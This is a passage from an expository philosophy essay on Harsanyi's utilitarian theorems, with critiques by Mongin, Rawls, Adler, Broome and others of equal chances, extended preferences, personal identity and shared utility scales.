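Without Uniformity, each observer has her own average. Suppose Bob scales the utilities by 2 and 3 as before, while Ann scales her own by 4 and Bob's by 3. Ann scores x at 2 and y at 1.5, so she ranks x higher and Bob ranks y higher. Both have imagined an equal chance of being either person and accepted the other's preferences, but they disagree about how much is at stake for Ann. Mongin calls the result without Uniformity the "Many Impartial Observers" theorem. He shows that the other premises aren't enough for a single utilitarian ranking, though Harsanyi's formal exposition in 1977 may suggest that they are. Grant and colleagues report that Harsanyi conceded in the same book that his axioms don't force all observers to agree, but claimed that they would agree if they knew enough about people's psychology, biology and culture.

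### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem uses no observer. It applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to each individual's preferences and to the moral ranking, and it replaces Acceptance with a Pareto principle for gambles. Under this principle, one gamble is morally at least as good as another if everyone finds it at least as good, and morally better if someone also prefers it.

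Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof for two people compares two coin tosses. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a utility of 0 for a coconut and 1 for a banana. Ann's utility for a strawberry is 0.7, and Bob's for an apple is 0.5. The moral scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. In the first toss, heads gives Ann a strawberry and Bob an apple, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann a strawberry and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob an apple. In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of an apple or a coconut. Both are therefore indifferent between the tosses, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are morally equal.

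The moral utility of giving both people their fruit is therefore the sum of what each gift would contribute if the other person got a coconut. When only Ann's fruit varies, the moral ranking must agree with hers, so her strawberry contributes 0.7 times as much as a banana would. If a banana for Ann alone has a moral utility of 0.4 and one for Bob alone has 0.6, giving Ann the strawberry and Bob the apple has a moral utility of 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.58.

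The weights of 0.4 and 0.6 are part of the moral ranking itself, whereas the 2 and 3 in the earlier example came from the observer's extended preferences. The aggregation theorem doesn't make the weights impartial. A moral ranking that counted Ann's utility 99 times as heavily as Bob's would satisfy every premise. Harsanyi's original version didn't even rule out negative weights, because its Pareto condition required only that two options be ranked as equally good whenever everyone was indifferent between them. Impartiality requires a further principle, such as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. In the impartial observer argument, impartiality comes from the equal chance of being each person. The aggregation theorem, however, requires no preferences about being other people and no probabilities of being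 them.

Harsanyi told d'Aspremont and Hammond (2001) in the interview *John C. Harsanyi* that his 1953 paper was a reply to Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage and that his 1955 paper continued it. According to Mongin and Pivato (2018) in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, the two papers share the idea of building a social welfare function from von Neumann and Morgenstern's decision theory.

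Harsanyi treated his impartial observer and aggregation theorems as separate supports for utilitarianism. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, he emphasised in 1977 that critics could refute his case only if both failed along with a third, the separability theorem, which Marcus Fleming first proved in 1952. A critic who thinks it makes no sense to imagine being someone else therefore still has to answer the aggregation theorem. Rejecting the independence axiom would undermine both of Harsanyi's arguments but not Fleming's, which doesn't involve probabilities. Fleming's argument assumes that when two outcomes differ only for two people, everyone else's situation has no bearing on which outcome is better.

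## Why the chances should be equal

Equal Chance gives the observer a probability of 1/n of being each person, and the proof turns these equal probabilities into equal weights. Harsanyi defended the premise very briefly in 1953. He claimed that an impartial person judges as she would in complete ignorance of her own position, and that she would be in this state if she had the same chance of getting each position. Mongin distinguishes two steps in this argument, from impartiality to ignorance and from ignorance to equal chances, and finds neither logically compelling.

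Scanlon's objection and the example of the judge who disregards her dislike of the defendant both concerned the first step. Someone who accepts that step can still doubt the second. An observer with no idea whether she is Ann or Bob might give each a probability of one half. But she might instead refuse to use probabilities, follow a hunch that she is Bob, or treat every probability as possible.

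### Dividing up the possibilities

The usual argument for a chance of one half is the principle of insufficient reason, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used. Under this principle, someone with no more reason to believe one possibility than another should consider them equally likely.

The standard objection is that the answer depends on how one divides the possibilities. Suppose a village with one landowner and nine labourers is choosing between two laws. The first gives the landowner a utility of 100 and each labourer 10, and the second gives the landowner 40 and each labourer 20. An observer who divides the possibilities by person has one chance in ten of being the landowner. She expects 19 under the first law and 22 under the second, so she prefers the second. If she divides them by social class, she has an even chance of being the landowner. She then expects 55 under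 the first law and 30 under the second, so she prefers the first. Dividing them by role is no better, since a labourer who is also a mother and the church organist would get three chances.

A defender of the principle can reply that the observer should use the finest division. The observer knows there are nine labourers, so if she has no more reason to think she is the landowner than to think she is any particular labourer, she must consider it nine times as likely that she is a labourer. This seems a good answer to the division by class, but it assumes that persons are the smallest units. Dividing lives into years would give a person who lives to 90 twice the chance of one who dies at 45. Stefánsson (2019) notes in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance* that the principle runs into trouble when several of the finest divisions are equally natural.

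Dividing the chances by person still leaves open how to identify each person. Mahtani (2017) argues in *The ex ante pareto principle* that a person's prospects can depend on the name or description used for them. In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, Mahtani gives the example of a doctor who has one dose of a medicine and is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda. She hears that Ms Smith has arrived and Ms Jones is late, but she doesn't know which of them is Alice. A full dose is worth 10 to a patient, half a dose 4 and no dose 0. If the first to arrive gets the full dose, Alice and Belinda each have an expected welfare of 5, so both seem better off than if the doctor splits the dose. But Ms Smith is certain to get 10 and Ms Jones 0, so splitting the dose is better for Ms Jones.

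The average avoids this problem because it is 5 whichever names the doctor uses. Changing the names redistributes the expected welfare without altering the total. A rule based on the worst prospect still depends on the names, since the worst prospect is 5 for Alice and Belinda but 0 for Ms Jones.

The names can still matter to Harsanyi's observer. Suppose she is one of the patients and remembers arriving first, but has forgotten her first name. She has an equal chance of being Alice or Belinda, yet she prefers to give the full dose to the first patient because she knows she is that patient. This couldn't happen if she knew every fact about the world except who she was, because she would then know that Alice was Ms Smith. When the outcome is also uncertain, an equal chance of being each named person makes her impartial only if she knows nothing else about herself that bears on who gets what.

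Mahtani also shows how to build something like the observer out of names. Suppose six people have expected welfares of 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and someone has thrown a die out of sight. Let "the G" stand for the first person if the die shows one, the second if it shows two, and so on. The G is equally likely to be any of the six, so the G's expected welfare is the average, 2. Five more names built in the same way cover the rest of the group, each with the same expected welfare. So if a policy counts as better for everyone whenever it is better for everyone under at least one set of names, the policy with the higher total almost always counts as better for everyone. This gives the utilitarian ranking without the need to explain why choices made in ignorance should settle what is right, which the philosopher Brian Barry thought Harsanyi had never done. But Mahtani considers this reading of "better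 for everyone" uncharitable, and prefers one on which a policy must be better under every set of names.

### Rawls and the worst position

John Rawls rejected equal chances in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He found "no objective grounds in the initial situation" for assuming them, since no known feature of a society supports them. He concluded that the parties in his original position should not use probabilities at all. Mongin points out that this goes much further than rejecting Laplace's principle.

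Rawls proposed that the parties follow the maximin rule, choosing the state whose worst position is best. Suppose state x gives three people utilities of 15, 12 and 3, and state y gives each of them 4. The average is 10 in x and 4 in y, but the parties would choose y under maximin because its worst position is better by 1. Rawls thought this caution was reasonable in the original position because the parties can secure a satisfactory minimum, care little about gains above it, and might otherwise end up with something intolerable.

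Harsanyi replied in "Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?" (1975). He imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job he must fly there, with a very small chance of dying in a crash. Under maximin, he should stay at home, which Harsanyi thought absurd. He argued that judging an option only by its worst outcome amounts to treating that outcome as almost certain. An observer who has no grounds for assigning the worst position a probability of 1/n surely has none for assigning it a probability close to 1.

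Rawls meant maximin for a society's basic institutions, not for small-scale choices. Harsanyi did not think scale could make this difference, and he considered the rule wrong in moral cases too. In one of his examples, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for only one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Giving priority to the worst off would mean treating the cancer patient.

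These examples count against maximin, but they don't show that the chances should be equal. Impartiality alone doesn't support Rawls's ban on probabilities either, since an equal chance of being anyone is already enough to stop Ann from favouring herself.

### Observers with their own probabilities

Mongin's alternative keeps probabilities but drops the requirement that they be equal. He works within Bayesian decision theory, which represents a rational person's uncertainty by probabilities. Its standard axioms imply that she has probabilities, but not which ones. Some Bayesians start from equal probabilities when they know nothing, while others accept whatever probabilities a person starts with.

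In his theorem, he infers each observer's probabilities by comparing her preferences when the chances of being each person are stated with her preferences when they are not. To link the two sets of preferences, he assumes that they agree when only one person's outcomes vary. When the observer disregards the possibility of being anyone but Ann, she ranks Ann's outcomes the same way whatever her chance of being Ann.

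Two observers both scale Ann's utilities by 2 and Bob's by 3, as in the earlier example. One thinks it 70 per cent likely that she is Ann and prefers x, as before. The other thinks it only 40 per cent likely, so she scores x at 0.8 and y at 1.8, and prefers y.

So the theorem determines the weights, but they may be unequal and may differ between observers, even if Uniformity holds. Pattanaik suggested in 1968 that society could combine its observers' moral rankings by applying Harsanyi's aggregation theorem to them. Mongin replies that the aggregation theorem fails when people differ in their probabilities as well as their utilities.

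Mongin also considers an observer who relies on objective frequencies. Harsanyi's observer knows the laws of psychology and might also know how common the causes of each person's tastes are, so she is far from completely ignorant. Mongin sees no reason why these frequencies should give everyone the same weight. They would if she counted only the people in her own society. For example, if nine in ten villagers share the same tastes, those tastes get nine tenths of the probability, as they do under equal chances. Frequencies from a wider population could give unequal weights.

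### Ignorance or equal treatment

Many of Harsanyi's followers would reply that Equal Chance is a moral rule requiring the observer to treat everyone equally, so it doesn't matter whether her evidence supports equal probabilities.

Mongin accepts that equal treatment may be a sound moral principle, but he thinks an argument that relies on it assumes too much of its conclusion. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms already supply the weighted sum, and Equal Chance, read as a moral rule, supplies the equal weights. He allows that basing moral judgments on extended preferences and Acceptance is a step that isn't obvious. But he thinks only ignorance can justify using extended preferences, so the followers must still explain why the same observer should be both ignorant and bound to treat people equally. If they instead read Equal Chance as a rule about what to believe in ignorance, they need Laplace's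 principle, and without it the weights may be unequal. Mongin admits that unequal weights may seem unpalatable, but prefers them because "at least, we do have an argument".

His charge is fair about the weights, but equal treatment doesn't by itself lead to averaging. Maximin also treats everyone equally, since it ranks outcomes the same way whether Ann or Bob is worst off. So a reader who starts with equal treatment still learns something from the theorem, if the axioms about gambles are acceptable.

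### Disliking unknown chances

Even if the observer gives herself a probability of one half of being Ann, we can still ask whether she should treat her situation like the toss of a fair coin. Stefánsson compares two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, but people aren't told which. Many people think heads is equally likely on both coins but would pay more for a bet on the fair one. This preference for known chances over unknown ones is called ambiguity aversion, and experimenters have found it among students, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives.

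Gajdos and Kandil (2007), in *The ignorant observer*, build a version of Harsanyi's argument that allows for this attitude. They represent complete ignorance by the set of all possible probability distributions over persons, instead of choosing one of them. Their axioms lead to the rule

V(x) = θ × (lowest utility in x) + (1 − θ) × (average utility in x),

where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how strongly the observer dislikes unknown chances. If θ is 0 the rule is Harsanyi's, and if θ is 1 it is maximin.

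For example, suppose one policy gives three people utilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another gives each of them 0.5. The first has an average of 0.6 and a minimum of 0.1, so its value is 0.6 − 0.5θ. The second has a value of 0.5 whatever θ is. The observer therefore prefers the first policy if θ is below 0.2 and the second if it is above. She is completely ignorant of who she is in both cases, so Gajdos and Kandil conclude that impartiality, understood as ignorance, isn't enough to choose between Harsanyi and Rawls.

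They favour a value of θ strictly between 0 and 1. At 1, the observer thinks that not knowing who she is would be no better than knowing she is the worst-off person, which they consider very implausible. At 0, she is indifferent to inequality in utilities. They also doubt that Rawls was firmly committed to maximin, because he wrote in 1974 that deeper investigation might show another conception of justice to be more reasonable.

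Their formula needs a common scale for everyone's utilities. They set each person's worst possible prospect at 0 and best at 1, assuming the observer thinks everyone could do equally well and equally badly. They consider the objection that a disabled person may be unable to become as well off as someone else, and reply that the possible states can include one in which that person isn't disabled. But then the scale depends on which states are included. Adding a state that is far better for Ann than any other shrinks all her other gains on this scale.

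Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* studies a wider family of rules that value each state by the least favourable weights in a set. It shows that a society's own preferences can usually reveal both the set of weights and the common scale. Under maximin, for instance, the ranking depends on the utility of whoever is worst off. The point at which that changes from one person to another shows the levels at which the two count as equally well off in the ranking. Harsanyi's average has no such switch, and in the family of rules running from it to maximin, it is the only one for which the method fails. The method can identify the scale used in a society's ranking, but it can't show that the scale is fair.

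Stefánsson uses ambiguity aversion to argue for a different conclusion. His choosers have some beliefs about their chances of belonging to each social group but aren't sure what those chances are. He borrows the philosopher Lara Buchak's principle that someone choosing for people whose attitudes to risk are unknown should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. He argues that ambiguity aversion is a reasonable kind of caution. With the fair coin, the chance of heads is certainly one half, while with the other coin it is either 0 or 1. The average chance is the same, but the second coin adds a risk about the chance itself.

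In the decision theory that Stefánsson developed with Richard Bradley, the value of an outcome can depend on how likely it was to occur. They reject what they call Chance Neutrality, the view that an outcome's earlier chance no longer matters once the outcome is known. For example, if a patient dies because he didn't get a kidney, it may matter whether he had the same chance of getting it as the other patients. Stefánsson proves that, given the rest of the theory, anyone who accepts Chance Neutrality must be indifferent to ambiguity.

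Behind the veil, the chance of belonging to a group reflects how welfare is distributed. Stefánsson imagines a society with two equally likely groups, whose positions have values of 9 and 4 apart from the distribution. The average is 6.5. If an unequal distribution reduces these values to 3 and 2, the society is worth only 2.5. He calls the resulting view distribution-sensitive utilitarianism but regards it as a form of egalitarianism, because the value of one person's welfare depends partly on how much others have.

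This example involves no ambiguity, since the chance of belonging to each group is exactly one half. Stefánsson uses ambiguity aversion only as a reason to reject Chance Neutrality, and he needs a more general aversion to risk to make the resulting view favour equality. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is rational. Stefánsson cites Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, who argue that it generally isn't, and Marc Fleurbaey, who thinks that it may be acceptable in personal choices but not in judgments about society. He also acknowledges that a utilitarian could stipulate that the observer knows her chances precisely. That would remove the ambiguity, but the utilitarian would then need a reason for making the chances equal, and the obvious one is that everyone deserves equal treatment.

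## Whether one can imagine being another person with that person's preferences

When the observer supposes she is Bob, she can rank two states by copying Bob's ranking, as Acceptance requires. She can't copy anyone when she asks whether to prefer being Bob in one state to being Ann in another, because neither of them makes that choice. She has to compare having Ann's income, health and tastes with having Bob's. Harsanyi called this method "imaginative empathy" (quoted in Adler 2014, *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*). One of his examples was a choice between eating meat with one's present tastes and eating fish with quite different ones.

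### Swapping circumstances and swapping convictions

An example from Amartya Sen shows why it matters how much of the other person the observer takes on. Suppose that in one state a devout Muslim has to eat pork and a devout Hindu has to eat beef, while in another the Muslim eats beef and the Hindu eats pork. Both prefer the second state, in which neither breaks a religious law.

An observer who imagines having only another person's circumstances keeps her own convictions. If she is a Muslim, both states give her an even chance of pork or beef, so she is indifferent between them, although both people affected prefer the second. If she also imagines having each person's convictions, she too prefers the second state, because the first would certainly make her break a religious law she accepts and the second would not.

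Now suppose the choice is between serving everybody pork and serving everybody beef. The observer must decide whether it is worse to eat pork as a believing Muslim or beef as a believing Hindu. Mongin explains that Sen was discussing a principle of justice that requires exchanging only circumstances, but that later readers have also taken the example to involve exchanging preferences. Harsanyi's mature theory requires exchanging both, and neither believer's own convictions can settle the comparison.

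### Who does the comparing

Suppose Ann is the observer and tries to imagine being Bob. If she takes on his whole mind, including his memories and standards, Ann no longer seems to be there to compare his life with hers. If she keeps enough of herself to make the comparison, she is imagining herself with Bob's income and some of his tastes rather than being Bob. According to Mongin, this was Jerome Rothenberg's main objection to Harsanyi in 1961, and Alfred MacKay raised it again in *Extended Sympathy and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1986).

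The objection seems to assume that Ann must be in Bob's state of mind while she judges it. People can decide that they would rather be sober than drunk without being drunk at the time. Similarly, Ann could work out what Bob's life is like for him and then, still as Ann, compare it with her own. But this reply leaves open what standard she should use. If she ranks the two lives by her own tastes, her judgment is no more impartial than that of the opera lover who approves of the opera house.

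Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, think extended preferences are less mysterious than critics suppose, although they reject them as a basis for comparing people's well-being. It is good English to say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus. John can't act on this preference, but the same is true of many ordinary ones. In an example they borrow from Kenneth Arrow, a sick person would prefer to be well even though nothing can cure him.

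They do reject one account of what such a preference is about. In their example, Makena prefers being herself and eating meat to being Laurence and eating fish. She can't be comparing her actual situation with one in which she and Laurence are the same person, because she knows that two distinct people couldn't have been one.

### Imagining being Napoleon

"Imagination and the Self", a 1966 essay in Bernard Williams's *Problems of the Self*, explains why people find it easy to imagine that they might have been somebody else. A woman can suppose that her parents had emigrated when she was two, then that she had had different parents, then that she had lived in another century. If she goes on long enough, all that remains of her is a bare centre of consciousness without a body, a past or a character.

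Williams argues that this bare self is an illusion. Suppose the woman thinks she might have been Napoleon, meaning that there could have been a Napoleon exactly like the real one except that he would have been her. All she could add to him is a centre of consciousness, which the real Napoleon already had, so she hasn't described any difference. Leibniz apparently made a similar point to a man who wished he were King of China, telling him that all he wanted was to cease to exist and for there to be a king in China.

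On Williams's account, someone who imagines being Napoleon is doing something like acting. He pictures the battlefield at Austerlitz from Napoleon's position and thinks "I have conquered", where "I" stands for Napoleon. The imagining involves only two people, himself and Napoleon. It doesn't show that the person imagining could have been Napoleon, just as playing the role didn't show that Charles Boyer could have been.

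Velleman (1996), in *Self to Self*, distinguishes two subjects of a mental image. When Velleman imagines the Battle of Austerlitz through Napoleon's eyes, he is the actual subject, since the image is in his mind. Napoleon is the notional subject, the person whose view the image represents. Velleman doesn't appear in what he imagines, so he isn't imagining that he and Napoleon are the same person.

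The distinction answers part of Rothenberg's objection. When Ann imagines being Bob, she is the actual subject and Bob is the notional one. She can imagine having all of Bob's mind and still be the one imagining it. But Harsanyi's observer is supposed to choose selfishly. If Ann is not part of what she imagines, she may learn what Bob's life is like for Bob, but her self-interest gives her no reason to want that life or avoid it.

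Velleman also contrasts imagination with memory. If someone remembers seeing a battlefield, the image comes from an earlier experience, and the "I" of the memory is whoever had that experience, without anyone having to stipulate it. To imagine being Napoleon, Velleman must first pick out Napoleon and stipulate that the view is Napoleon's, so he is only pretending to think of Napoleon as "me". An observer who has lost track of who she is doesn't have to pretend when she wonders whether she is Bob, because her "I" already refers to one of the residents, who may be Bob.

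### Three readings of an extended alternative

What Ann has to imagine depends on what j stands for in the pair (x, j). Mongin distinguishes three possibilities. In the first, j is just a name, so the pair means being Bob himself in state x. In the second, j lists properties of Bob's preferences, such as how averse he is to risk. In the third, j stands for the causes of those preferences, such as his wealth, which economists generally think affects attitudes to risk.

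If j is a name, Williams's problem arises directly, because Ann has to consider being a different individual. Velleman's distinction explains how she can imagine Bob's point of view, but not how that point of view could have been hers.

If j is a list of properties, Ann can suppose that she shares Bob's aversion to risk while still being Ann, so she doesn't have to imagine being identical to him. Rothenberg could still object that she is imagining someone like Bob, not Bob himself. Mongin thinks a person is, in a sense, more than any list of abstract features. That may not matter for a moral ranking, as long as the list contains everything that affects how well Bob's life goes. But a list of only his preferences would leave out his health and income.

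Harsanyi himself favoured the reading on which Ann considers being in state x under the influences that shaped Bob's preferences. She uses psychology to deduce what she would then want, much as she might predict the effect of a drug on her appetite. She doesn't have to imagine Bob's mind from the inside, so she remains herself and the resulting judgment is plainly hers. Mongin concludes that Harsanyi can avoid debates about personal identity. Harsanyi does have to assume that Ann could have been under those influences and still been Ann, but this is much easier to accept than that she could have been Bob.

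Adler objects that the causal reading leaves out too much. Suppose Bob has a mild health problem that has no effect on his preferences. An observer who considers only the causes of Bob's preferences would ignore the problem, even though it makes his life worse. Harsanyi can reply that his observer also takes on each person's objective position, which includes health and income. But this brings back the question of whether Ann could have occupied every part of Bob's position.

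### Empathy and sympathy

Writers on extended preferences often use "empathy" and "sympathy" interchangeably, and several call the approach "extended sympathy". Adler distinguishes the two terms, following the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who gives the example of a child about to fall down a well. Someone who empathises with the child feels the child's fear, or an imagined copy of it. She may then want to help, but she could also remain indifferent or even enjoy the child's fear. Someone who sympathises is concerned for the child's safety for the child's own sake.

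Harsanyi sometimes called his observer sympathetic, but Mongin firmly classifies the theory as one of empathy rather than sympathy. The observer needs to understand people, possibly by deduction alone, and a historian could use the same understanding without wishing anyone well. Mongin finds sympathy only in Acceptance, which puts the observer on Bob's side.

### Adler's case against empathy

Adler calls a person paired with an outcome a "history", meaning a life that this person might lead. A history has the same form as an extended alternative, and Adler's "spectator" ranks histories as Harsanyi's observer ranks extended alternatives. But Adler objects to the idea that the spectator ranks them by asking which person's attributes she would rather have.

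In Adler's example, Sue Dean, who was born in 1980, compares two lives. In one, Cleopatra rules Egypt and the Romans imprison her for life after the battle of Actium. In the other, Shakespeare struggles for money, is happily married and writes *Hamlet*. To compare them by empathy, Sue must consider being born in the first century BC and being born in the sixteenth century. Adler thinks the rough date of a person's birth is plausibly essential to her, meaning she couldn't have existed without it. If so, Sue is comparing two impossibilities. Even if Ann and Bob are the same age, the same difficulty arises if, say, a person's DNA is essential to her.

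Sue could leave out the attributes she couldn't possibly have, and imagine having only Cleopatra's power, wealth and tastes. This works only if the omitted attributes make no difference to how well a life goes. It also fails if people's psychological histories are essential to them, because Sue would then have to leave out most of what it was like to be Cleopatra. And she may be barely able to imagine some attributes that she could have had. Adler thinks, for example, that Sue could have been male, but that she would find it hard to picture this well enough to form a stable preference.

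Another suggestion is that Sue compare only what the two lives feel like from the inside. Adler replies with a character he calls Fakespeare, who has all of Shakespeare's experiences, including his confidence in his plays, but whose plays are junk. Adler thinks Shakespeare has a much better life, though someone who believes that only experiences matter would disagree. If Adler is right, comparing only experiences leaves out something that matters to well-being.

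Adler also considers the suggestion that Sue should think "I am Cleopatra" without thinking that Sue Dean is Cleopatra, which is the suggestion closest to self-locating uncertainty. If she knows who she is, he argues, she can only treat this as fiction, and people's preferences about fiction are a poor guide to what is good for anyone. Sue might want to live contentedly as an accountant until she is 80, but prefer a story in which she becomes an addict and is killed at 50, just after resolving to quit. If she doesn't know who she is, "I am Cleopatra" is true for all she knows, but Adler says she then lacks the self-knowledge that a well-informed preference requires. She can't tell, for example, whether her parents indoctrinated her into having that preference.

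His other main objection is that people prefer things for many reasons besides their own good. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger later recovers, but Parfit never hears about it, so Parfit's wish comes true without making his life any better.

Adler shows that the same thing can happen with extended preferences. Suppose five people have incomes of $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000. A spectator who cares equally about everyone won't mind whether she has the lowest income or the highest, because the same five people have the same five incomes either way. Yet the person with $100,000 is better off than the person with $20,000, other things being equal, if both want more money.

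Harsanyi can reply that his observer is selfish and so would prefer the $100,000. But a preference about oneself need not be selfish. In another of Adler's examples, a spectator who believes that wrongdoers should go to prison prefers being a wrongdoer who is caught to being one who escapes. This preference concerns what happens to him, but it isn't a preference for what is good for him. So Harsanyi must restrict the observer to preferences about her own good, and to do that he needs some idea of what is good for a person before he consults her preferences.

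### Judging lives from the outside

Adler replaces empathy with sympathy. To rank two histories of the same person, the spectator asks which she would prefer if she cared only about that person. Sue can ask, out of concern for Cleopatra, whether it would be better for Cleopatra to die of a snakebite after Actium or to spend her life in a Roman prison. Both outcomes are possible, and Sue doesn't appear in either. This concern also excludes preferences unrelated to Cleopatra's good. When the spectator ranks her own possible lives, such concern is self-interest.

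The method doesn't extend directly to histories of two different people. If Robert has to compare Maurice's life in one outcome with Jean's in another, he can't care only about Maurice and only about Jean at the same time. Adler therefore has Robert judge which of the two would be better off. This is a judgment about well-being, not a preference, but Adler thinks the same views about what makes a life go well would guide both Robert's judgments and his preferences. Adler allows spectators to reach different rankings and bases comparisons of well-being on the rankings of many spectators.

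This avoids the impossible comparisons but gives up part of Harsanyi's project, which was to derive comparisons between people from the observer's preferences. For the comparisons Harsanyi most needed, Adler's spectator has to start with a judgment about who is better off. Adler can say that such judgments are still evidence about well-being, especially if well-informed spectators agree, but they don't explain the comparison in terms of what anyone wants.

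If the observer judges lives only through sympathy, she may know that she is Ann, so ignorance of who she is no longer makes her impartial. It is also hard to see how sympathy could guide her through an identity lottery. Out of concern for Bob, she can want him to face one gamble rather than another, but in a lottery that might make her either Ann or Bob, there is no single person for her to be concerned about. She could still average everyone's well-being, but she would be choosing to give each person a weight of 1/n rather than deriving that weight from her chance of being that person. She would therefore need a different argument for averaging, such as the aggregation theorem.

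Self-locating uncertainty could still come in after the observer has judged how good each life in the town is for the person living it. She would then suppose that one of these lives is hers, without knowing which, and want her own life to go well, whoever she is. She would face a gamble over lives she has already judged, so she needn't imagine having Bob's mind. She also needn't consider anything impossible, since no centred world requires Sue Dean to live in ancient Egypt.

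Adler's complaint about missing self-knowledge is weaker against this observer, because she knows how every resident was brought up and doesn't know only which resident she is. But if she knows that Ann loves opera and Bob hates it, she can work out which of them she is by asking herself whether she loves opera. She must therefore be unaware of her own tastes as well as her identity. She must also judge lives by a standard that Ann and Bob share, because if only Ann judged lives that way, the observer would know that she was Ann.

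## Whether all observers would share one scale

To compare Ann's life with Bob's, the observer needs a scale that covers both. Harsanyi's conclusion holds only if every observer uses the same scale, a premise called Uniformity. Without it, changing a single scaling factor can reverse the ranking. In the earlier example, an observer who scaled Ann's utilities by 2 and Bob's by 3 ranked state y above state x, while a second observer, who scaled Ann's by 4 and Bob's by 3, ranked x above y.

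Both observers accept the other three premises and disagree only about gambles over which person to be. The first is indifferent between x and y when she has a 60 per cent chance of being Ann. The second is indifferent at about 43 per cent, because three sevenths of 4 equals four sevenths of 3. An equal chance, 50 per cent, lies between these two figures, so the first observer prefers y and the second prefers x.

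Harsanyi's conclusion requires less than uniformity. One observer might add 5 to all of Ann's scaled utilities because she would love to be Ann, while another subtracts 5 because she would hate it. They would disagree about whose life is better, but they would still rank every pair of states alike, because the constants cancel in any comparison of states. They only need to share the ratio of 2 to 3, which fixes how much a gain for Ann counts against a gain for Bob.

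### Harsanyi's causal argument

Harsanyi defended Uniformity in his 1977 book with an argument about where preferences come from. It has four steps:

- Everybody's preferences have causes. If Ann loves opera and Bob hates it, something made them different, such as their genes or their schooling.
- The psychological laws that lead from causes to preferences are the same for everyone.
- So anyone under the influence of the causes that formed Bob would have Bob's preferences, and would assign the same utility as Bob to any income or other objective position.
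- An observer's utility for being Bob in state x is the utility she would assign to Bob's position in x under those causes. All observers therefore assign it the same number.

The last step uses the causal reading of an extended alternative, in which j stands for the causes of person j's preferences. Harsanyi wrote the observer's utility as a function of an objective position and a set of causes. He argued that psychological laws determine the form of this function, so it "must be the same for all individuals" (quoted in Mongin). He admitted that nobody knew these laws in enough detail to use them. Mongin reads him as holding that observers might disagree only because of this ignorance.

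Kenneth Arrow similarly suggested in 1977 that people would have the same utility function if the list of goods included the ability to enjoy wine as well as the wine. Serge-Christophe Kolm had argued in 1972 that when two people's preferences differ, whatever causes the difference can be counted as part of what they are comparing. For example, Ann prefers opera to football and Bob prefers the reverse. But if they compare opera plus an upbringing that leads to a love of opera with football plus an upbringing that leads to a love of football, Kolm thought their preferences must be identical. He called this shared ranking a fundamental preference.

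### Causes and objects of preference

The philosopher John Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this confuses what produces a preference with what the preference is about. In one of his examples, a person cares more about comfort and less about excitement as she gets older. At age t, she ranks combinations of comfort, c, and excitement, e, by the formula

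(t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

The formula ranks the combinations she might have at one age, but comparing its values at two different ages doesn't show which age she would prefer. Suppose c is 100 and e is 10, so that their logarithms to base 10 are 2 and 1. The formula gives 1.2 when she is 20 and 1.8 when she is 80. If we multiply the formula by 100/t, it still describes her preferences correctly at every age, since all the numbers for a given age change in the same proportion. But the values are now 6 at age 20 and 2.25 at age 80, which reverses their order.

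Harsanyi's function has the same limitation. Given the causes of Ann's preferences, it can rank the things she might get, and likewise for Bob. But if we doubled all the numbers for Ann's causes, which would turn the first observer's 2 into the second observer's 4, the function would fit the psychological facts about her preferences equally well.

Kolm's proposal to include the causes of preferences in the object of preference doesn't help, because the person comparing the lives still has preferences with causes of their own. Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, because an academic has a slight chance of making a worthwhile contribution to knowledge. He knows he wouldn't value knowledge this way if he were a financial adviser, but he does value it now, and he expects a financial adviser would have the opposite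 preference. He calls it a "fantasy" that people can escape the influence of their values by thinking about what caused them.

Broome's example concerns which life to have, and disagreements of that kind can cancel out of the average. But the values behind them can also affect how large other people's gains seem. Suppose state x gives Ann, an academic, a research grant, and state y gives Bob, a financial adviser, a bonus. Both accept that Ann wants the grant and Bob wants the bonus. Ann thinks the chance to make discoveries adds a great deal to a life like hers, so she multiplies her own utility by 4 and Bob's by 3. Bob thinks it adds less, so he multiplies Ann's utility by 2 and his own by 3.

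An observer who doesn't know whether she is Ann or Bob may still have the values of one of them. As Greaves and Lederman point out in another context, having preferences is different from knowing that one has them. If the observer is Ann with amnesia, she may care about knowledge more than money, and this will affect her choice even if she can't explain it. If we take away her values altogether, she has no basis for preferring either life.

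Broome also considers an argument for Uniformity that doesn't mention causes. If Ann had all of Bob's characteristics, none of her own personality would be left. So Bob's life would be exactly as good for her as it is for Bob, or as it would be for anyone else. If people always prefer what would be better for them, they must all have the same preferences between whole lives. Broome accepts everything except the assumption about preferences. Ann's preference for her own life can't make it true that she is better off than Bob. At most, rational and well-informed people will prefer the better life because they can tell it is better. Broome doubts even this, because he and the financial adviser value different things and neither seems irrational or misinformed. He suspects that economists who accept the argument are assuming that a good life consists of a single thing, such as happiness, so that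 any two lives can be ranked by how much of it they contain.

### The banker and the shoemaker

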